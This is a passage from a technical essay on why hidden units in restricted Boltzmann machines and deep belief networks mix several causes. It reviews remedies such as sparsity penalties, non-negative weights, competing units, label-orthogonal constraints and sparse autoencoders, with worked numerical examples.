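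The same target does harm when bars appear at other frequencies. If each bar appeared in only a sixteenth of the images, a unit that responded to either of two bars would be on in 12.1% of them, so the penalty would favor units that merge bars. In Saund's dense images, each bar is present 62.5% of the time, so a unit aligned with one bar would be on five times too often. A unit that turned on only when four particular bars were all present would be on in 15% of images, much closer to the target.

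In the 2026 bars experiment, removing the penalty made recovery less reliable. Each bar appeared in an eighth of the images, so the experiment tested the penalty on the kind of data where it should help, according to this arithmetic.

### Forbidding negative weights

Two of the explanations lead to different predictions about an RBM whose weights can't be negative. If units need negative weights to suppress overlapping features, the constraint should make them worse detectors. Saund, however, attributed mixing to stray votes that other units cancel. Without negative weights, no hidden unit can vote for white to cancel a stray vote for black, so training should push the stray weight towards zero, reducing mixing.

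Both effects are plausible. In the bars test, units can work without suppression when bars are rare, but much less well when images are crowded. On the 5 × 5 grid, a unit could have equal positive weights to the pixels of row one and turn on when at least four of them are dark. If noise flips one pixel in ten, this unit detects the row 92% of the time and gives a false alarm in 1.8% of images without the row. On Saund's dense 8 × 8 images, a similar unit that needs seven of its eight pixels detects the row 81% of the time and gives a false alarm in 11% of images without it.

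A strict ban on negative weights also limits what the model can represent. Turning any unit on can only make the others more likely to be on, so no two pixels can be negatively correlated. The model therefore can't represent Saund's rectangles, where a rectangle in one position on the left excludes the other two positions. Adding more layers with the same restriction doesn't help. A softer penalty on negative weights avoids the problem but still allows some suppression.

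### Making units compete

In several bars experiments, a bar went missing because two units had learned the same one. Competition between units should prevent this. Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, trained a layer of 2,000 units without labels. For each image, their fast version of the method does the following:

1. Rank the units by the input they receive from the image.
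2. Move the weights of the top unit towards the image.
3. Move the weights of a lower-ranked unit, such as the runner-up, away from the image by a smaller amount (0.4 times as much in the MNIST experiment).

The rule also keeps the overall size of each unit's weights fixed, so a duplicate unit that ranks second for the pattern it has learned shifts its weights away from that pattern.

On MNIST, some units learned parts of digits, such as a slanted line or a corner. Others stayed mixed, at least with respect to digit class; one responded to fours and fives, and another to twos and fours. Many units also had strong negative weights, which Krotov and Hopfield trace to the third step. In the sample they show, the largest positive weight was 0.585 and the most negative was −0.48.

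This rule can produce mixed units: the units differ from each other, as competition requires, but neither aligns with a single feature. Suppose features A and B share no pixels, and A alone, B alone and both together are equally common. There are two units, and the runner-up moves away with strength 0.4. In one stable outcome, the first unit wins whenever A is present and the second wins only when B appears alone. The first unit's weights to B's pixels are then 0.3 times as strong as its weights to A's. The second unit has weights of 0.6 to B's pixels and −0.8 to A's, so A suppresses its response to B.

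Learning this way barely reduced accuracy on digits. With a supervised output layer on top, the network misclassified 1.52% of test digits, compared with about 1.5% for a network of the same size that learned entirely from labels. The gap was larger on small colour photographs, where its error was 49.25%, compared with 44.74% for the network trained on labels. Because this isn't a generative model, it has no likelihood to compare with an RBM's. The units also compete only during training. Once the weights are fixed, each unit's response to an image doesn't depend on the others, so one active unit still can't explain away the evidence for another.

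### Letting units explain an image jointly

To allow explaining away, one can split the hidden units between two RBMs that generate their hidden states independently. Each pixel then adds the inputs it receives from both. Let x_i be the input to pixel i from the first RBM without unit j, and y_i the input from the second RBM. With s(x) = log(1 + e^x), the total input to unit j in the first RBM is

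c_j + Σ_i [v_i W_ij + s(x_i + W_ij) − s(x_i) − s(x_i + y_i + W_ij) + s(x_i + y_i)]

If the second RBM contributes nothing, the four extra terms cancel, leaving the ordinary RBM rule. In the earlier three-pixel image, where features a and b share the middle pixel, each feature can be given its own RBM with pixel biases of −3 and weights of +6. When b is on, the extra terms for the middle pixel sum to −2.95. This divides the odds that a is on by 19, the same factor by which the single RBM made the features occur together too often. The features are now independent when the model runs freely, and b can explain away the evidence for a.

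But the computer then has to update the hidden units repeatedly, instead of using the single upward pass that makes a DBN fast to train. Features in the same RBM also largely keep the old problem, so the benefit depends on whether training puts competing causes in different RBMs. The calculation doesn't show that it will.

*Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) proposes keeping one RBM but adding interactions among more than two variables at a time. Methods that pool several filters into one response discard some of the causes, and this change aims to separate them without that loss.

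### Learning which connections to keep

If stray connections are the problem, a network could learn which connections to have. In *Learning the Structure of Deep Sparse Graphical Models*, Adams, Wallach and Ghahramani (2010) built a belief network that does this. All its connections point downwards, as in the lower layers of a DBN, and the number of units and layers isn't fixed in advance.

Under the network's prior, a hidden unit is more likely to gain a connection if it already has many. In one setting of this prior, a unit that connects to 30 of the first 99 pixels connects to the hundredth with probability 0.30. The hundredth pixel can also connect to new hidden units. The prior generates each hidden layer's connections to the layer above in the same way, until a layer has none. Training on images then changes these probabilities. The network also infers its hidden states jointly, so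 one active unit can explain away another.

Adams and colleagues used the same prior settings for three sets of images and got very different connections:

- On photographs of 40 people, units picked out mouth shapes, glasses, facial hair or skin tone, and largely ignored the rest of the face. A typical network had three hidden layers of about 70 units each.
- On handwritten digits, with 50 training examples of each, first-layer units had very few connections and deeper units activated sets of blobs.
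- On video frames of one person making different expressions, a typical first-layer unit connected to many pixels.

Adams and colleagues attribute the wide connections learned from the video to correlations across the whole image, since every frame shows the same person. This supports the co-occurrence explanation, because the same prior produced narrow or wide units depending on which pixels varied together. A unit with wide connections can still align with a single cause. For example, a slight turn of the head changes pixels across the frame, so a unit aligned with that movement would need many connections.

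The glasses and facial-hair units look like the best candidates for alignment, but the evidence consists of pictures of their connections. To confirm alignment, an experimenter would compare the glasses unit's response to faces with and without a beard while keeping the glasses unchanged. The network also differs from an ordinary DBN in both its connections and its inference, so we can't say which difference produced these features.

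Finding reasonable reconstructions took a few hours of computing even on these small datasets. Adams and colleagues didn't expect the method to compete with carefully tuned supervised networks, and they didn't compare its likelihood with that of a fully connected network.

### Reserving units for a known property

If we already know one property of each image, we can assign a unit to that property. In *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries*, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Cocco and Monasson (2022) first showed that ordinary training doesn't do this. They trained an RBM with 400 hidden units on unlabelled images of zeros and ones. A linear classifier could then tell the digits apart almost perfectly from the inputs to the hidden units, but it used all the units, and changing the few most correlated with the digit wasn't enough to control which digit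 the RBM generated.

Their method needs a label u for some of the images, such as 1 for a smiling face and 0 for any other. For each pixel, they compute its covariance with the label:

q_i = ⟨u v_i⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨v_i⟩

The vector q points from the average image without the property to the average image with it. They then require every constrained hidden unit μ to satisfy

Σ_i q_i w_iμ = 0

where w_iμ is its weight to pixel i. The unit's input is then uncorrelated with the label. After each training step, they restore this condition by subtracting from the unit's weights whatever part lies along q. They leave one or a few units free of the constraint, and the property mostly ends up there.

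#### What the free unit controls

With every unit constrained, the RBM generated ambiguous images. The digits were blurred mixtures of zeros and ones, and the faces had darkened eyes or half-open mouths, so it was hard to tell whether they wore glasses or were smiling.

Freeing one unit restored clear examples of both kinds. In the digit RBM, that unit predicted the digit very well, and switching it during generation turned zeros into ones. The RBM for faces had 5,000 hidden units and learned from about 200,000 photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 black-and-white pixels. Switching its free unit added or removed glasses, and switching the free unit in a second RBM added or removed a smile. Most other facial features stayed the same for at least the first few steps. For the digits 0 to 3, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues used three free units, one each for 1, 2 and 3, and the RBM generated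 zeros when all three were off.

This is strong evidence that one unit can control a chosen property. It's weaker evidence of alignment, because the method removes correlation with a label, not dependence on a cause. In the earlier case, A and B are each present in half of the images and appear together in 40%. If each covers five pixels and A is the label, q is 0.25 on A's pixels and 0.15 on B's. A constrained unit with weights of 1 to B's pixels then needs weights of −0.6 to A's, so its total input when B is present falls from 5 to 2 if A is also present. The unit can still detect B if its threshold is low enough, but the margin is smaller, and the unit is mixed because its input depends on both features.

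The free unit has the opposite problem. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues found that its weights were roughly proportional to q in several experiments. In this example, its weights to B's pixels would be 0.6 times as strong as its weights to A's. Turning the unit on would produce typical images that contain A, most of which also contain B, rather than adding A and leaving everything else unchanged. The constraint therefore works best for a property that is independent of the other causes.

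Information about the label also survives in the constrained units. For example, if a unit's input is always 0 for one digit and equally often +1 or −1 for the other, the average is 0 for both, but the size of the input reveals the digit. With all units constrained, a sufficiently complex classifier could still recover almost the full bit that distinguishes zeros from ones. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues therefore tried a second constraint, which also matches the variances and covariances of the inputs between the two classes. It removed much more of the information, but the generated digits got worse.

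#### The price in likelihood

They measured how much the first constraint lowers the log likelihood on three kinds of data: images, the Ising model and a family of protein sequences. The Ising model is a grid of magnetic spins that tend to agree with their neighbours, and the label was the direction in which most spins pointed. The protein sequences were labelled as bacterial or eukaryotic (from organisms such as animals and plants). The table gives the loss in log likelihood per pixel, spin or sequence position, with the loss as a percentage of the unconstrained RBM's log likelihood in brackets.

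| Data | Every unit constrained | One unit free |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 0.016 (30%) | 0.005 (10%) |
| Ising model | 0.18 (40%) | about 0 (about 0%) |
| Protein sequences | 0.09 (6%) | 0.04 (3%) |

For the Ising model, an RBM with one unit reserved for the overall direction of the spins fits about as well as an ordinary RBM. This supports the explanation that units fail to align with single causes because alignment makes almost no difference to the training objective.

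On the digits, by contrast, a loss of 0.005 per pixel adds up to roughly 6 bits per image over 784 pixels, so the objective clearly favors spreading a digit's identity over many units. But this loss doesn't measure the effect of alignment alone, because the constraint also forbids some aligned units. A unit perfectly aligned with a curved stroke, for example, would break the constraint by being active much more often for zeros than for ones. Part of the loss may come from excluding useful units like this one.

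Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues also worked out why the constraint reduces the model's fit to the data, using a simplified model with one on/off hidden unit and the rest Gaussian. The constrained units can't represent any variation along q, so the loss of fit depends on how much the images within each class vary in that direction. Suppose the variance within each class is 4 in one direction and 1, the noise level, in all the others. By their formula, the loss is zero if q is at right angles to the high-variance direction, about 0.7 bits per image if the angle is 45 degrees, and about 1.2 bits if the two directions coincide. Isolating a property therefore reduces the fit less when the pixels that reveal it don't vary much for other reasons.

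The method needs few labels, because it uses them only to estimate q. On the digits, estimates from very small labelled samples had an average cosine similarity of at least about 0.6 with the full-data q, where 1 means the same direction. An RBM trained with one of these rough estimates still produced recognisable digits controlled by its free unit, though they were noisier. But someone has to know the property in advance, so the method can't find causes nobody has thought to label.

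### Recovering causes from mixed units

Instead of changing the units, one can leave them mixed and look for the causes afterwards. This doesn't affect the network's likelihood at all. A sparse autoencoder takes the activities y of a layer, computes a longer list of numbers z, keeps only the k largest and rebuilds the activities from them:

z = TopK(Ey)

y′ = Dz

Training adjusts the matrices E and D to make y′ as close as possible to y. Ideally, each entry of z will follow one cause, even though each unit in y follows several.

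Suppose a layer stores three features in two units, as three directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, the activities point along its direction, and an autoencoder with three entries can identify it. If all three are equally strong, the activities cancel to zero, and no method can recover them. Sparsity makes recovery possible. In compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, a rule of thumb is that recovering n features takes about k ln(n/k) units, up to a constant factor, if at most k are present at once. With 1,024 features and 32 present at a time, this is about 111 units before applying the constant.

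Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, tested this on synthetic data with 1,024 known features, of which 32 or 64 were present in each example. They mixed the same features differently into two layers, each with fewer units than features, and trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer. They measured how well linear regression could predict one layer from the other. With the original activities, the match got worse as the number of units fell, even though both layers stored the same features. With the autoencoders' outputs, the match was much better, and above the rule-of-thumb number of units it approached the result for decoders trained on the true features.

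This is good evidence that mixed units can preserve information about causes that seems lost when we look at each unit separately. But Liu and colleagues gave their autoencoders the number of features and how many are present at once, and nobody knows either of these for real images. Their theory also assumes that the features are uncorrelated. They expect the main conclusions to hold for features that co-occur, but leave the size of the effect to future work.

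The linear regression score doesn't establish alignment, because linear regression works as well on a rotated code as on an aligned one. Keeping only the k largest outputs discourages rotation, since a rotated code would use two of those k places for a single cause, but the score doesn't measure whether the code is rotated.

Separate runs can also disagree, as Paulo and Belrose report in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025), which Liu and colleagues cite. A feature that appears in only one run may depend more on the random starting weights than on the data, which makes it a poor candidate for a cause. Agreement between runs is some evidence that a feature matches a single cause, but not proof, because every run could merge two causes that usually occur together.

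The method may recover features less accurately from a DBN than from the synthetic data, where each unit's activity was a weighted sum of the features. A DBN unit passes its input through a sigmoid, and overlapping features don't simply add up in the pixels. A sparse autoencoder also can't recover a cause that the layer never recorded, such as the features that the toy networks dropped when images were crowded. Even when recovery works, the original units stay mixed, so turning one on still changes several things in the generated image.

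### What mixed units are good for

Aligned units are easier for people to interpret, but another part of a network may work better with mixed ones as input. Rigotti and colleagues argued this about the brain in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013). Their argument concerns a linear readout, which compares a weighted sum of the units' activities with a threshold.

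Suppose that a readout should turn on when exactly one of A and B is present. It can't do this from two aligned units, because, like a first-layer unit, it can only draw a linear boundary. Adding a mixed unit that needs both causes solves the problem:

| A | B | Unit that needs both | A + B − 2 × (unit that needs both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

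There are 16 possible yes-or-no rules for two causes. A readout can compute 14 of them from the two aligned units, and all 16 once it also has the third unit. With three causes, it can compute only 104 of the 256 possible rules from three aligned units, but it can compute all of them if it also has a unit for each pair and one for all three together.

Mixing helps the readout only when a unit responds to the combination of A and B in a way that no weighted sum of the separate causes can reproduce. Replacing A and B with their sum and difference adds nothing, because the readout could already compute both. A DBN's hidden units can provide the useful kind of mixing because they have thresholds. If every first-layer unit were perfectly aligned with A or B, a second-layer unit would have the same limit as the readout, so some mixing in one layer lets the next represent more complicated patterns.

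Mixing can also protect against noise. If each of the four combinations of A and B has its own unit, exactly one unit is on at a time, so any two combinations differ in two units. With two aligned units, neighbouring combinations, such as A alone and A with B, differ in only one. If A and B are each present half the time, both codes average one active unit per image. The mixed code is therefore more robust for the same average activity, but it needs twice as many units.

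Using one unit per combination of causes is a weakness when training examples are limited. Suppose a readout learns to detect A only from images without B. If units align with single causes, it learns to use the A unit, which works just as well when B appears. With one unit per combination, it learns to use the unit for A alone. When A and B appear together, that unit is off and the unit that turns on was never active during the readout's training, so the readout misses A.
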